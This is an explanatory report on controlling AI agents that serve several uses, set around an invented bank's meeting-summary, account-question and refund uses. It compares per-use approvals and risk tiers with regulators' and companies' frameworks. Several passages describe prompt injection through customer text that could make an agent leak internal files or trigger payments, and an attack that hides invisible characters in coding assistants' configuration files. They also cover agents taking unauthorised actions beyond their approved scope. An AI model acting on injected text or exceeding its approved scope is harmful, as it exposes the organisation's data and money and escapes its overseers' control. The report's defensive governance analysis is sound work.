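# Controlling AI agents that serve several uses with different levels of risk

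## What does it mean to approve an AI agent for a use?

An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans steps and takes actions through tools to reach a goal. If a customer complains about a double charge, an agent can look up the account, find the second charge and refund it, whereas a plain chatbot can only explain how to dispute it. Organisations increasingly give one agent several jobs, since software that reads documents and sends messages for one department can do the same for another. Some of these jobs are much riskier than others. A poor summary of a staff meeting wastes a little time, while a mistaken payment loses money that the organisation may never recover.

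For this reason organisations approve agents job by job. A *use case* is a defined job for which an organisation deploys an agent, together with the job's users, data and affected people. An *approved use* is a use case that the organisation has reviewed and permitted, with stated limits. Approval covers a particular agent doing a particular job, so it does not carry over to another job, even if the agent already has every tool that job needs. Controlling a multi-use agent is largely a matter of keeping it within its approved uses when it is capable of more.

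### The parts of an agent

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, publishes the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) to guide organisations that deploy agents. The framework says there is no consensus on what an agent is, so it relies on features that agents commonly share. They plan, make decisions and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets.

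An AI agent is built around a language model, which interprets requests and works out what to do. Its instructions are plain-language text describing the agent's role and limits. Memory holds information from earlier in a session or from past sessions. Tools connect the agent to other systems, such as a database, an email account or a payment service. Shared protocols standardise how agents communicate with tools and with each other. IMDA divides the controls on an agent into access controls (what the agent can see, use or change), guardrails (checks that monitor and constrain its behaviour) and human approvals. Logs record what the agent did.

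An organisation can limit what an AI agent does because the model only requests actions, and the surrounding software either carries them out or refuses. Suppose a customer writes that the bank charged a fee twice. The model reads the message alongside its instructions and drafts a plan to find the account, compare the charges and refund one of them. It then produces a request to the account-lookup tool. Ordinary software runs the lookup and returns the result to the model as text, and the model produces a second request, to the payment tool. The model has no direct access to the payment system, so the organisation can put a limit in the software that does not depend on the model's good behaviour.

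One measure of how much an agent can do is its *action-space*, the range of actions its tools and permissions allow. An agent confined to a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) cannot affect any other system; one with internal tools can search the organisation's databases; one with external tools can reach other companies' services. An agent that can only read data can do less than one that can also write it. Some agents operate a whole computer and browser, clicking and typing as a person would. Their action-space is so wide that listing every action in an approval is nearly impossible.

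*Autonomy* is how far an agent decides for itself how to reach its goal. It depends partly on the agent's instructions, since an agent that follows a detailed procedure has less to decide than one told to use its judgment. It also depends on human involvement, for which IMDA describes four levels: a person approves every action, approves at significant steps, approves only at critical steps, or only observes and perhaps audits the record afterwards.

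An agent's autonomy and its action-space can vary separately, so an approval that specifies only one does not limit the other. IMDA gives the example of a software-engineering agent. One version can search and read any file without asking but cannot change anything, so it has a good deal of autonomy in a small action-space. Another can browse the web and modify files, but only with a person's approval at each step or under a fixed procedure.

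### When the output is an action

A plain language model produces text, which somebody usually reads before anything happens. An agent can also act, for example by issuing a refund, sending an email or changing a record. A reviewer who checks only the wording of the agent's answers will miss most of what could cause harm.

IMDA lists the harms that malfunctioning agents can cause: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches, and disruption to connected systems. Several of these start with the same errors that models make when they only write text. In one of IMDA's examples, a model invents an inventory figure, and the agent then orders far too much or too little stock. If the model had only put the figure in a report, someone could have questioned it before ordering stock.

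Unauthorised action is the harm most closely tied to approval. It covers anything the agent does outside its permitted scope, including any step it takes without the human sign-off that company policy requires. A refund issued without that sign-off is unauthorised even if the refund itself is correct. An organisation can call an action unauthorised only if it has already written down what it authorised, and vague approvals leave a lot of room for argument about what was allowed.

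### What an approval contains

A hypothetical bank has one agent that can search documents, send messages, look up customer accounts and issue refunds. The bank wants it to summarise internal meetings (use A), answer customers' questions about their accounts (use B) and issue refunds up to a limit (use C).

One list of what a bank could document about an agent comes from US banking supervision. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners in November 2026, using "super intelligence" as its term for AI. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document what an agent is and is not designed to do, who or what may invoke it, which data and systems it may access, which actions it could take, and when a person must review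 or suspend it. The bank's inventory may then link those boundaries to an owner. The framework creates no requirements, but the list is still a good checklist, particularly because it includes what the agent is not designed to do. A statement of purpose alone leaves people guessing whether the agent may also be used for related jobs.

Ownership needs care because the people accountable for a use may not be the people who maintain the agent. IMDA makes an organisation's leaders responsible for defining permitted use cases, including limits on data access, and product teams responsible for design and testing. It also describes how the professional services firm PwC Singapore divides responsibility for a system that drafts sections of internal reports. A use case owner confirms that the job serves a legitimate business need and remains accountable for responsible use. A technology risk team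 advises on controls, a separate group builds and maintains the system, and subject specialists review the drafts. At the invented bank, one technical team would maintain the agent while three business owners were accountable for its uses, so a change that suits one owner could alter the risk that another has accepted.

The approval also assigns a *risk tier*, a category of expected harm that fixes in advance which controls apply. Expected harm combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. This definition of a risk tier follows *Risk Tiers*, a memo by Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The memo is about the most advanced AI systems and the companies that develop them, but the idea also applies to a bank's refund agent. Fixing the controls in advance matters because the bank commits to them for high-tier uses before anyone has a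 particular project to defend. Caputo and colleagues add that if no mitigation brings the risk down to an acceptable level, the developer should not deploy the system.

For the invented bank, the three approvals might look like this:

| | Use A: meeting summaries | Use B: account questions | Use C: refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Summarise internal meetings for the people invited | Answer customers' questions about their own accounts | Refund fees that the bank charged by mistake |
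| Who may invoke it | Employees invited to the meeting | A logged-in customer | A logged-in customer |
| Data | Transcripts and related internal documents | That customer's account and the bank's published terms | That customer's fee history and the refund policy |
| Permitted actions | Read documents; send the summary to invitees | Read the account; reply to the customer | Read the fee history; refund up to $200 to the same account |
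| Prohibited uses | Messages outside the bank; appraisals of staff | Changes to records; investment advice | Refunds above $200; payments to any other account |
| Owner | Head of operations | Head of customer service | Head of payments |
| Risk tier | Low | Medium | High |

These tiers are only a first guess. For example, Use A would look less harmless if the agent sent the wrong people a summary of a meeting where the bank's board discussed a takeover.

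The owner's signature on an approval records the organisation's decision to tolerate the remaining risk of a use. It does not certify that the use is safe. IMDA points out that some risk always remains after an organisation has chosen suitable uses and limited the agent, and that the organisation has to decide whether it can tolerate that risk.

### One set of rules for three jobs

Use A would barely work if the bank took the simplest approach and applied one set of rules, strict enough for refunds, to every use. Under those rules, the agent could see only one customer's records at a time, would keep no memory between sessions, and would need an employee's approval before it sent or changed anything. A useful summary of a weekly project meeting draws on last week's notes and several internal documents, which the agent couldn't reach, and somebody would have to approve each summary before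 colleagues received it. Employees would probably go back to taking their own notes.

Now suppose the bank picks rules loose enough for meetings, which let the agent search broadly across internal documents and send messages without review. During a refund conversation, the same agent reads text from a member of the public while it has access to internal files and a payment tool. That text might contain a prompt injection, which is text an attacker writes so that the model treats it as instructions. A successful injection could extract a document or trigger a payment. The agent doesn't need broad document access to handle refunds, and that access increases what an attacker could gain.

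The bank therefore needs different limits for different uses, and it can set them in two ways. A *fixed control*, such as the $200 cap, is a limit set before deployment that does not change with the task. An *adaptive control* is a limit that changes during operation depending on the task, the user, the data or the estimated risk. For example, the bank might make the payment tool available only while the agent is handling a refund request from a logged-in customer.

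With fixed controls, the reviewer can read the list of permissions and work out the worst case before approving the agent. Fixed controls also block legitimate work whenever the list omits a permission that the work needs. IMDA observes that current authorisation systems typically grant static, predefined access, whereas agents in more complex settings need fine-grained permissions that may change with context, risk and objective. But with an adaptive control, the reviewer approves a rule for changing permissions, and that rule can go wrong. If the software mistakes a customer's question about refund policy for a refund request, it opens the payment tool in a conversation that the bank approved only for answering questions.

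The bank could build a separate agent for each use. IMDA leans toward this approach in its case study of OpenClaw, an open-source personal-assistant agent, where it advises against a single "all-powerful" agent and prefers several with narrow rules. This is probably right for use A, since meeting summaries have little to do with customers. Uses B and C are harder to separate, because a customer who asks why a fee appeared will often ask for the money back two messages later. Either the agent then gains a permission mid-conversation, or it passes the customer to another agent. Agents can share work in sequence, under a supervisor, or as a swarm that hands tasks around. Splitting the agent narrows each set of permissions, but the bank still has to control what happens when one use turns into another.

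### Why older approval practice fits badly

Before they had to approve AI agents, banks already reviewed the statistical models behind lending, pricing and fraud detection, and from 2011 US regulators' guidance on model risk shaped those reviews. On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance with a joint revision, which the OCC issued as Bulletin 2026-13 and the Federal Reserve as SR 26-2.

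The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". A typical example is a credit model, which estimates the probability of default from income and debts. The guidance says the danger lies in the decisions people make based on such estimates. It therefore recommends that developers start with a clear statement of purpose, that the model generally be validated before first use, and that the bank then compare the model's outputs with what actually happened.

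That last step works poorly for an agent. The bank can compare its default estimates with actual defaults a year later, but a conversation about an account has no single correct value to compare it with. For refunds, the bank could and should check whether each customer was owed the money. Yet the agent might open another customer's records before reaching a correct refund, and a comparison of outcomes would count that case as a success.

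The OCC bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI models from the guidance, describing them as "novel and rapidly evolving". Generative AI produces text, images or other content, and includes the language models inside agents. The agencies plan to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

Despite the exclusion, a bank that deploys a refund agent still has to decide how to control it, with less help from its regulators. According to the Federal Reserve text, a bank's own risk management and governance should guide its choice of controls for tools that the guidance leaves out. The OCC's shorter bulletin does not include this statement. Even for the models it covers, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

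The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the old framework did not suit language models but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement. The 2011 guidance dealt with individual models, each with a named owner and an independent validator. Agents often work in networks, where one agent's output becomes another's input and a flawed decision can spread before anyone notices. The piece cites a Deloitte Global report in which nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, while only 21% had a mature way of governing them. The objection is somewhat weaker now that the OCC (2026) has given its examiners the November framework, which the OCC describes as more applicable to agents, though that framework is not binding either.

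One part of the older practice applies fairly well to agents, and it comes close to an argument for approving their uses one at a time. The Federal Reserve text warns that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk, and it recommends further analysis and a review of existing controls before a bank extends a model to a new use. It also says that even a sound and accurate model can carry high risk when somebody misapplies it.

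Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), drew the boundary differently. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that the guidelines it issued on 7 October 2026 apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert confirms in its entry *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* that this includes AI agents. Institutions have until October 2027 to meet the first expectations and until October 2028 to meet the rest. Tan also reports that MAS intends to consult the industry in 2027 on what additional guidance for agents would be useful.

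## Should the risk tier belong to the agent, the use or the single action?

The invented bank gave each use its own tier: low for meeting summaries, medium for account questions and high for refunds. It could instead have rated the language model, the whole agent or each action the agent takes. The choice matters because everything in a rated unit gets the same controls, set by its tier. Too large a unit puts meeting summaries under refund rules, and too small a unit leaves somebody maintaining hundreds of ratings. It is probably most workable to give each use a tier and set a ceiling on what the agent may do in any use. The ceiling is there because the alternatives catch risks that a use-level tier misses.

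### Rating the model

Rating the model takes the least work. A bank might build ten agents on two models and need only two reviews. Those reviews would also find weaknesses that affect every use, such as a tendency to invent figures or to be misled by prompt injection. But they would miss most of what makes one use riskier than another. The bank's meeting summaries and refunds rely on the same model, but refunds are riskier because they involve a payment tool that can move money. Engin and Hand (2025) write in *Towards Adaptive Categories* that a model poses minimal risk when it helps with creative writing, while the same model needs stringent oversight when it supports clinical diagnosis.

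Rating models also encourages reviewers to treat the most advanced model as the most dangerous. The overarching principle of the framework the OCC issued for bank examiners in November 2026 is that a bank's controls could become more intensive as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. Under the framework, a bank may classify risk by those consequences, by how much agency it transfers to the system and by the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting. At the invented bank, a short script that paid a refund whenever a customer ticked a box marked "charged twice" would belong in a higher tier than the most capable model on the market, if that model only summarised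 meetings.

A model's capability still has some bearing on the risk tier. A capable model can do more with a web browser than a weak one, so giving it a browser has larger potential consequences. This is a reason to assess the model and its tools together, which a rating of the model alone doesn't do.

The OCC uses "Super Intelligence" to mean the technologies that federal law previously called AI, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so the term includes ordinary customer-service agents. AI researchers usually reserve it for systems far more capable than people. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that the order makes the new term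 the federal government's preferred one in official documents.

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), the bulletin that announced the framework, presents it as support for examiners who evaluate banks' everyday use of the technology. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves with the framework. The OCC calls the text a "living document" and says that AI helped prepare it and that a person then reviewed, edited and approved it.

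According to the OCC, examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks need not define a separate risk appetite for it. A wrong refund is an operational or compliance risk that the bank already has people to manage, though the agent may make such errors larger or more frequent. This fits well with setting tiers by consequence, since the bank can compare the refund agent with a refund clerk. But the principle is a supervisor's judgment, and the OCC offers no data on whether banks that set tiers by consequence have fewer incidents.

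### Rating the agent

Rating the whole agent means assessing the model with its tools, memory and permissions, which helps reviewers find risks that arise because several uses share them. At the invented bank, searching documents for meetings looks manageable, and so does reading customers' messages to answer account questions, but an agent that does both exposes internal files to prompt injection. A reviewer who assessed each use separately could easily miss this. IMDA recommends taint tracing, in which reviewers map all the workflows and follow where untrusted data could travel.

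Rating each agent as a whole takes little work, because each needs only one review. IMDA already advises organisations to issue and track every agent's identity centrally, so that they can find anomalies and remove agents that nobody needs. An organisation that does this already has a list of agents to rate. But a single rating has to suit the agent's riskiest job, which brings back the problem of having one set of rules for everything.

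The pharmaceutical company MSD told IMDA that it governs agents according to five levels of agency, based on the scope of an agent's actions and permissions, the human oversight it has, and the data and context it can reach. Agents at the lower levels go through a lightweight process, and those in the middle go through the company's established AI impact assessment. Higher levels require escalation to an enterprise architecture review, with testing where appropriate. MSD considers monitoring insufficient for the highest levels. It is building software that enforces policy while agents run, and will not enable higher levels of autonomy until that software is in place.

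This is useful for a company with 75,000 employees because reviewers spend little time on the many agents that can't do much. But agency is a better guide to how unpredictable an agent is than to how much harm its mistakes could do. MSD uses agents to help produce clinical trial protocols, and an agent that drafts one section under a fixed procedure has little agency. If it gets a dose wrong and the reviewer misses the mistake, the consequences could still be severe. MSD's account also lacks the figures that would show how well the pathways sort agents, such as how many agents sit at each level, how many incidents each level produced, and how often a lightly reviewed agent turned out to need closer review.

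Stability Solutions, a company that builds blockchain systems for verifying data, treats its agents differently depending on whether they serve employees or outsiders. Its 26 internal agents run around the clock and have access to as much company information as possible. They write code, resolve network problems and warn engineers when a planned upgrade would clash with a marketing campaign. The company judged "Howard", an agent that answers outsiders' questions, to be riskier because strangers could compromise it. Howard therefore has its own memory, containing only information that the internal agents have selected. Employees vet outsiders' messages before Howard receives them. The company also added explicit guardrails and defined Howard's personality to reduce the chance that it discloses secrets.

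Outside exposure is a good reason for more controls, and the invented bank's account questions involve the same exposure. However, two parts of the arrangement look weak. The internal agents choose what information Howard can use, so a mistake by one of them could make a trade secret available to outsiders. And an agent that deals only with employees isn't necessarily low-risk if it can also write code and alter a network. Stability expects to drop the human vetting as Howard becomes safer and more reliable, but its account doesn't include the number of attempted attacks, blocked messages or leaks, which anyone would need to decide when to drop it.

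### Rating the use

The OCC's framework mostly assumes that banks will rate the risk of each use. The first of its six pillars, Purpose, defines the actions an agent is permitted to execute, and its only component is "Defined Purpose and Permitted Use". Morrison Foerster explain that a bank may document these boundaries before deployment and again after a material change, and may link them in its inventory to the agent's provenance, autonomy, monitoring and continuity arrangements.

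Under the second pillar, the OCC has examiners consider the consequences if an agent's output or action is not fit for purpose, so they need to know the purpose before they can assess the risk. For example, a meeting summary that leaves out one speaker's objection may be fit for reminding colleagues of their tasks but would be unfit as the official minutes of a disciplinary hearing.

According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may assess each use case before deployment and again when it changes materially. The bank could consider the consequence of the decision, reversibility, customer and financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability, provenance, the scope of permissions, and dependence on other systems. The framework also gives an example of how to assign tiers.

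IMDA similarly treats the use case as the thing to assess, and divides its factors into those that affect impact (how severe a harm would be) and those that affect likelihood. It does not say which unit each factor describes. For an agent like the bank's, the last column of this table gives a reasonable allocation:

| Factor | Affects | What raises the risk | Mainly a fact about |
|---|---|---|---|
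| Domain and use case | Impact | Little tolerance for error, as in financial transactions; support for many or critical business processes | The use |
| Sensitive data | Impact | Access to personal or confidential data, especially with memory that persists between sessions | The use and the agent |
| External systems | Impact and likelihood | Data can leak to other companies, and untrusted web content can carry attacks | The agent |
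| Scope of actions | Impact | Ability to change data as well as read it; a wide range of tools | The agent |
| Reversibility | Impact | Steps that are hard to undo, such as emails to outsiders or contracts | The action |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Freedom to choose every step instead of following a procedure | The use and the agent |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Many steps, or difficult analysis at each step | The use |
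| Outside provider | Likelihood | A vendor's agent whose workings the organisation cannot see well | The agent |
| System complexity | Likelihood | Several agents that decide together or hand work to each other | The agent |

By these factors, the bank's provisional tiers look about right. Refunds involve money, personal data, text from the public and a tool that changes records. Meeting summaries involve none of these, unless the meeting was sensitive. But at least half of the table describes the agent or the action rather than the use. The head of customer service, who owns the account-questions use, knows what customers ask and how much a wrong answer matters, but probably doesn't know whether the agent keeps memories between sessions. A use-level review needs to get that information from whoever maintains the agent.

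Use-level tiers have two other weaknesses. They treat every action within a use alike, so a $5 refund to a customer of twenty years gets the same controls as a $200 refund on an account opened yesterday. They also depend on how someone defines the use. A team that wants a low tier can describe its project as "drafting replies", even if employees will send nearly every draft unread.

Assigning a risk tier to each use takes more administrative work than assigning one to each agent, but the work is still manageable. Each use needs its own review and its own owner, so the work falls to people who understand the job. The workload grows as the organisation finds more uses for the agent, which is roughly when the agent needs closer supervision.

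### Rating the action

The most precise option is to rate each action, such as reading a file, sending a message or paying money. Tencent does something close to this with CodeBuddy, a coding agent that its engineers use. Tencent told IMDA that the agent can read files without approval. It needs approval to modify them, and that approval expires at the end of the session. It also needs approval to make network requests or run operating system commands, although approval for a command can become permanent for that command or project.

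If each action has its own risk rating, a system can catch the dangerous step inside an ordinary job. For example, it can let an agent investigate a billing problem freely and stop it only when it tries to move money. The ratings also carry over easily from one use to another, because a payment is the same action whichever conversation leads to it.

The name of an action is a poor guide to its consequences in a particular case. Reading a public help page and reading a file of passwords are both "read". Tencent deals with this partly by letting users and organisations set permissions for each project, so an action's rating depends partly on the use. The defaults are looser for an internal documentation site, for example, and stricter where the agent can reach secrets or live systems. Tencent also describes a developer who has permanently approved a harmless command for fetching documentation.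 If a later command follows a similar pattern but adds an instruction to write an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again, which it would not do if it rated the command only as "fetch a web page".

Sequences of actions are even harder to rate, because rating each step separately misses the risk of combining them. Looking up a list of customers may be low-risk, and so may sending an email, but an agent that does both in that order could have leaked the list.

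The number of ratings also grows quickly as the thing being rated gets narrower. Suppose a bank has two models, ten agents, four uses for each agent and six kinds of action in each use. Rating the models takes two decisions, rating the agents ten, rating the uses 40 and rating the actions 240. The bank could rate far fewer actions by keeping one shared catalogue of them, but it would lose the context that made the ratings accurate. Rating actions also creates work at run time, because each action above some tier interrupts a person for approval, and people who approve requests all day stop reading them. Tencent cites this approval fatigue as a reason for its adjustable settings.

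Dayos, a company that automates business software, found a unit between the use and the action. It built an agent to handle all its internal IT requests and scored each type of ticket on the severity of a mistake, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. A ticket type is narrower than "IT support" and broader than a single command. The scores produced the following tiers, as IMDA records them:

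| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Propose a solution, adjust it if the user objects, and close the ticket | A reviewer audits a cross-section of cases biweekly |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Updates to the chart of accounts, corrections to data mappings, failed connections between systems | Check logs, query systems, find the probable cause and propose a fix | An engineer signs off before anything executes |
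| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing | Staff do the work themselves |

Dayos is the clearest company example because each tier changes what the agent can do. The engineers spend their time on the 40% of tickets where they are most likely to prevent harm. Dayos also bars the agent from the top tier, and says it will reconsider particular tasks there only after new safeguards have proved effective in real environments.

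Some of Dayos's tier assignments are debatable. Dayos argues that errors in tier 1 cause no lasting damage because every action there is reversible. A password can be reset again, but if the agent gave the first reset to an impostor, nobody can undo what the impostor read in the meantime. The placement of access requests is also questionable, since granting one can amount to changing a permission, which belongs in tier 3. And although Dayos fixed the tier of each ticket type in advance, the agent reads each ticket and judges how urgent and complex it is. A misread ticket could receive the wrong controls before any person sees it.

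Dayos reports that it retired its old ticketing system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence costs. It does not report error rates for any tier, the number of misrouted tickets or the findings of its biweekly audits. Its account therefore shows that a company can run a scheme like this, but not whether the tiers are set correctly.

### Whether fixed tiers can keep up

Engin, a researcher at University College London, and Hand, a statistician at Imperial College London, raise a different objection that applies to all four units. They argue that fixed categories are insufficient on their own because, after an agent is classified, developers update the model, the data changes, and people come to rely on the agent more than anyone planned. In one of their examples, lenders classified credit-scoring algorithms as tools that support a human decision. Reviewers then deferred to the scores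 more and more, until the algorithm was in effect making the decision, although its official category stayed the same.

Engin and Hand propose tracking each system along three dimensions. *Decision authority* is whether the person or the machine really decides. *Process autonomy* is how far the system runs without human intervention. *Accountability configuration* is how responsibility for the outcome is divided among the people and organisations involved. They give the example of an AI system for dispatching emergency services. At first, human dispatchers make the decisions and everyone knows who is responsible. As the city expands the system, it acts more in real time and responsibility spreads across dispatchers, developers and city managers, even though the use is still emergency dispatch.

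They would keep categories, but have organisations measure the dimensions continuously and set thresholds that people can move as evidence accumulates. Body mass index, for example, is a continuous measure, and doctors use cut-offs at 25 and 30 to decide when to intervene. Lenders likewise score borrowers on a continuous scale, then loosen or tighten the cut-off as the economy and their appetite for risk change.

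One threshold that Engin and Hand describe is the point where people can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples. At the invented bank, an employee could check every refund during a pilot with 20 a day, but only a few once there were 2,000 a day. The description of the approved use, the $200 cap and the owner would not change, but the bank would be trusting the agent far more.

The main reply is that much of an organisation's work needs risk tiers that stay fixed. An auditor has to test an agent against the requirements that applied on a given date. A manager has to hire and train human reviewers for high-tier uses months ahead, and cannot do so if a use moves between tiers every few weeks. The law also has to specify when a duty begins, and the EU's AI Act does so through categories of system.

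Engin and Hand anticipate part of this. They accept that rules which change too quickly create uncertainty, and they compare the danger to a statistical model mistaking noise for a signal. They answer that organisations can get certainty from a transparent process, because a company would know the dimensions, the current thresholds and the procedure for changing them. That may satisfy a regulator who wants to know that changes are principled, but it is less useful to the manager, who needs to know how many reviewers to hire.

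The credit comparison is also weaker than it looks. Lenders can test whether a cut-off is in the right place because they see which borrowers repay, but nobody has a comparable record for "decision authority". Engin and Hand acknowledge that their paper contains no empirical data and that validated measures remain future work. They point out that economic statistics such as GDP are also constructed measures, and that credit scoring developed gradually. That is fair, but a bank that adopted the method now would be relying on an early version. Lenders also relax their cut-offs when they want to lend more. A bank that wanted to automate more refunds would be tempted to do the same, which fixing controls in advance should prevent.

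### A ceiling for the agent and a tier for each use

A two-level scheme keeps fixed categories but separates an agent's jobs. The organisation first sets a ceiling on the tools, data and amounts the agent may have in any use, and on the tier of use it may serve. Each use then gets its own tier, with narrower limits beneath the ceiling. At the invented bank, the ceiling could allow document search, messages, account lookups and refunds up to $200, and rule out all other payments and changes to records. Meeting summaries would get light controls and refunds strict ones, even though one agent does both.

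The ceiling has to restrict combinations of permissions as well as single ones. If the bank just added together the permissions its three uses need, the agent could search internal documents while talking to a customer and leak what it found. Reviews of each use on its own would miss this risk, so the ceiling should also prohibit document search in any session with a member of the public.

This arrangement meets the practical demands fairly well. The bank with ten agents and 40 uses would maintain 50 ratings, compared with 240 if it rated actions. An auditor could check that no use exceeds its agent's ceiling and that each use has the controls its tier requires. The head of payments would know which uses need reviewers. If the bank later wanted the agent to send appointment reminders, it would need to review only that use, provided it stayed within the ceiling. Letting the agent waive $2,000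 mortgage fees would exceed the ceiling, so the bank would have to review the agent itself again.

This two-level approach answers only part of Engin and Hand's objection. The same model can now carry different tiers in different contexts, which addresses their point about creative writing and clinical diagnosis. The ceiling also stops an agent from gradually acquiring tools that no one approved. But neither level changes when employees stop checking refunds, or when a model update makes the agent more careless within its limits.

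The bank could cover that gap by using changes in the dimensions to trigger an investigation. Engin and Hand suggest that a hospital audit how often clinicians override a diagnostic system, and the bank could do the same for refunds. If employees rejected 8% of proposed refunds in January and 1% in June, the agent might have improved or the employees might have stopped checking. The owner should investigate which happened, and the tier should stay the same until the owner decides. This is close to the hybrid that Engin and Hand recommend, in which categories serve as "regulatory anchors" and the dimensions adjust oversight within them.

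People still disagree about whether a good measurement should ever loosen controls without a person's decision. For refunds, it probably should not, because a missing check can lose the bank money many times over before anybody notices, while an unnecessary one delays a customer's $40. Automatic tightening is easier to defend, as long as somebody can reverse it if the alarm is false.

Actions within each use still need some attention. The bank can single out the few that are much harder to undo than the rest, as Dayos did with ticket types, rather than rate all 240. For refunds, it might let the agent pay up to $50 on its own and require an employee's approval above that, up to the $200 cap.

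The scheme is weakest when one use turns into another, such as when a question about a fee becomes a refund request. The ceiling permits the refund, but the limits on account questions do not. If the software misidentifies the current use, the agent therefore operates under the wrong tier, even if the bank chose the tiers carefully.

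## How is a tier calculated, and when does the score mislead?

The invented bank's tiers for its three uses were first guesses. A scoring method breaks such a guess into separate questions, gives each answer a number, and turns the numbers into a tier using a rule anyone can check. This makes it easier to see where two reviewers disagree. It also makes the result look more precise than it is, because the numbers come from the same people who would otherwise have guessed the tier.

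Two recent frameworks for agents are both abbreviated ARC, so they are called TrustX and GovTech here. TrustX produces a tier, while GovTech produces a list of risks and the controls for each.

### From twelve scores to a tier

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) sets out a method for organisations that build their own agents. The assessor records the agent's name, industry and region and chooses one of seven types, such as knowledge assistant or transaction agent. The assessor then uses a checklist of six properties to establish whether the software is an agent: it has a goal, receives information, can act, repeats that cycle, adapts to feedback and has a stopping point. The checklist does not affect the tier.

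The tier depends on an autonomy level and on twelve risk dimensions. The autonomy level runs from L1, where the user directs every action, to L5, where the user can only watch. The assessor scores each dimension 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high). The software adds the scores, divides by the number of dimensions that apply to that type of agent, and also keeps the highest single score. These rules then set the tier:

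| Tier | When it applies | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1: low | Every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5 | Documentation, basic human oversight, audit logs |
| 2: medium | The highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5; autonomy levels L3 and L4 also lift a borderline case from low to medium | Limits on the model's behaviour, a kill switch, closer monitoring |
| 3: high | Any dimension scores 3, or the autonomy level is L5 | Third-party validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators, possibly board approval |

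Finally, the assessor ticks further risk factors, such as processing payments or making credit decisions. These factors change which controls the software recommends, but not the tier.

In practice, an agent's TrustX tier depends only on its highest score. Liu and colleagues also use the average score, with a cut-off of 1.5, to separate low-risk agents from medium-risk ones, but this cut-off can never change a result. The scores are whole numbers, so an agent whose highest score is 1 has an average of exactly 1, and an agent whose highest score is 2 is in tier 2 whatever its average. All twelve dimensions count equally, although the paper lists a "weighting formula" among its contributions.

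Twelve dimensions with three levels each allow 531,441 combinations of scores. Under this rule, only one of them leads to tier 1, and 4,095 lead to tier 2. Real agents aren't spread evenly across the combinations, but tier 1 is still very hard to reach because it requires, among other things, a person involved in every action, no confidential data, and no memory even within a session.

Liu and colleagues defend this strictness with what they call the "critical dimension" approach, in which no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one. In one of their examples, a decision support system averages only 1.42 but belongs in tier 3 because it works with regulated data, such as clinical records. They accept that the rule might discourage useful tools, and mention the ambient voice technology that Britain's National Health Service introduced despite its high-risk features.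 They respond that an early warning gives developers time to build guardrails. That is reasonable for a single agent, but if most of a bank's agents end up in tier 3, the tier no longer helps the bank decide which of them to examine first.

Liu and colleagues report no validation on deployed agents. They scored seven illustrative profiles, one for each type, and say the profiles reflect typical deployments rather than specific systems. Four scored in tier 3, three in tier 2 and none in tier 1.

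The transaction agent's profile looks wrong. The agent executes purchases and payments, but it scores 1 for action authority, the score for software that only reads or advises. The rubric gives a 3 for "full transaction execution authority". Changing the 1 to a 3 raises the total only from 15 to 17, but it moves the agent from tier 2 to tier 3. The people who wrote the rubric scored the agent this way, so a busy project team could do the same.

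Coding assistants have their own extension, because they write code that other software runs and often have direct access to systems. The extension replaces the six-property checklist with a list of 20 capabilities, and the general list of risk factors with 20 specific ones. Liu and colleagues based these risk factors on disclosed incidents and attacks, including one that hides invisible characters in configuration files to manipulate the code an assistant writes. The assessor also picks one of four deployment models: autocomplete, an agent that edits files with approval, an agent that works for 30 minutes or more and may skip approvals, and an agent connected to production systems.

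The calculation doesn't use the capabilities or the deployment model. They help the assessor score the twelve dimensions, but they don't match the scores very well. Liu and colleagues expect an autocomplete tool to be in tier 1, but their own example is in tier 2 because it remembers the current session and can access confidential source code. Most coding tools a company would want to use do both.

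### From capabilities to controls

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents the framework from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. The framework traces risks to an agent's components, the design of the system around it, and its capabilities, meaning the actions it can take on its own. It lists 13 capabilities, including code execution, internet access and business transactions. It assesses capabilities rather than tools because many search tools enable the same action, while one tool for a code repository can enable a dozen. A list of controls for each tool would also be out of date almost immediately.

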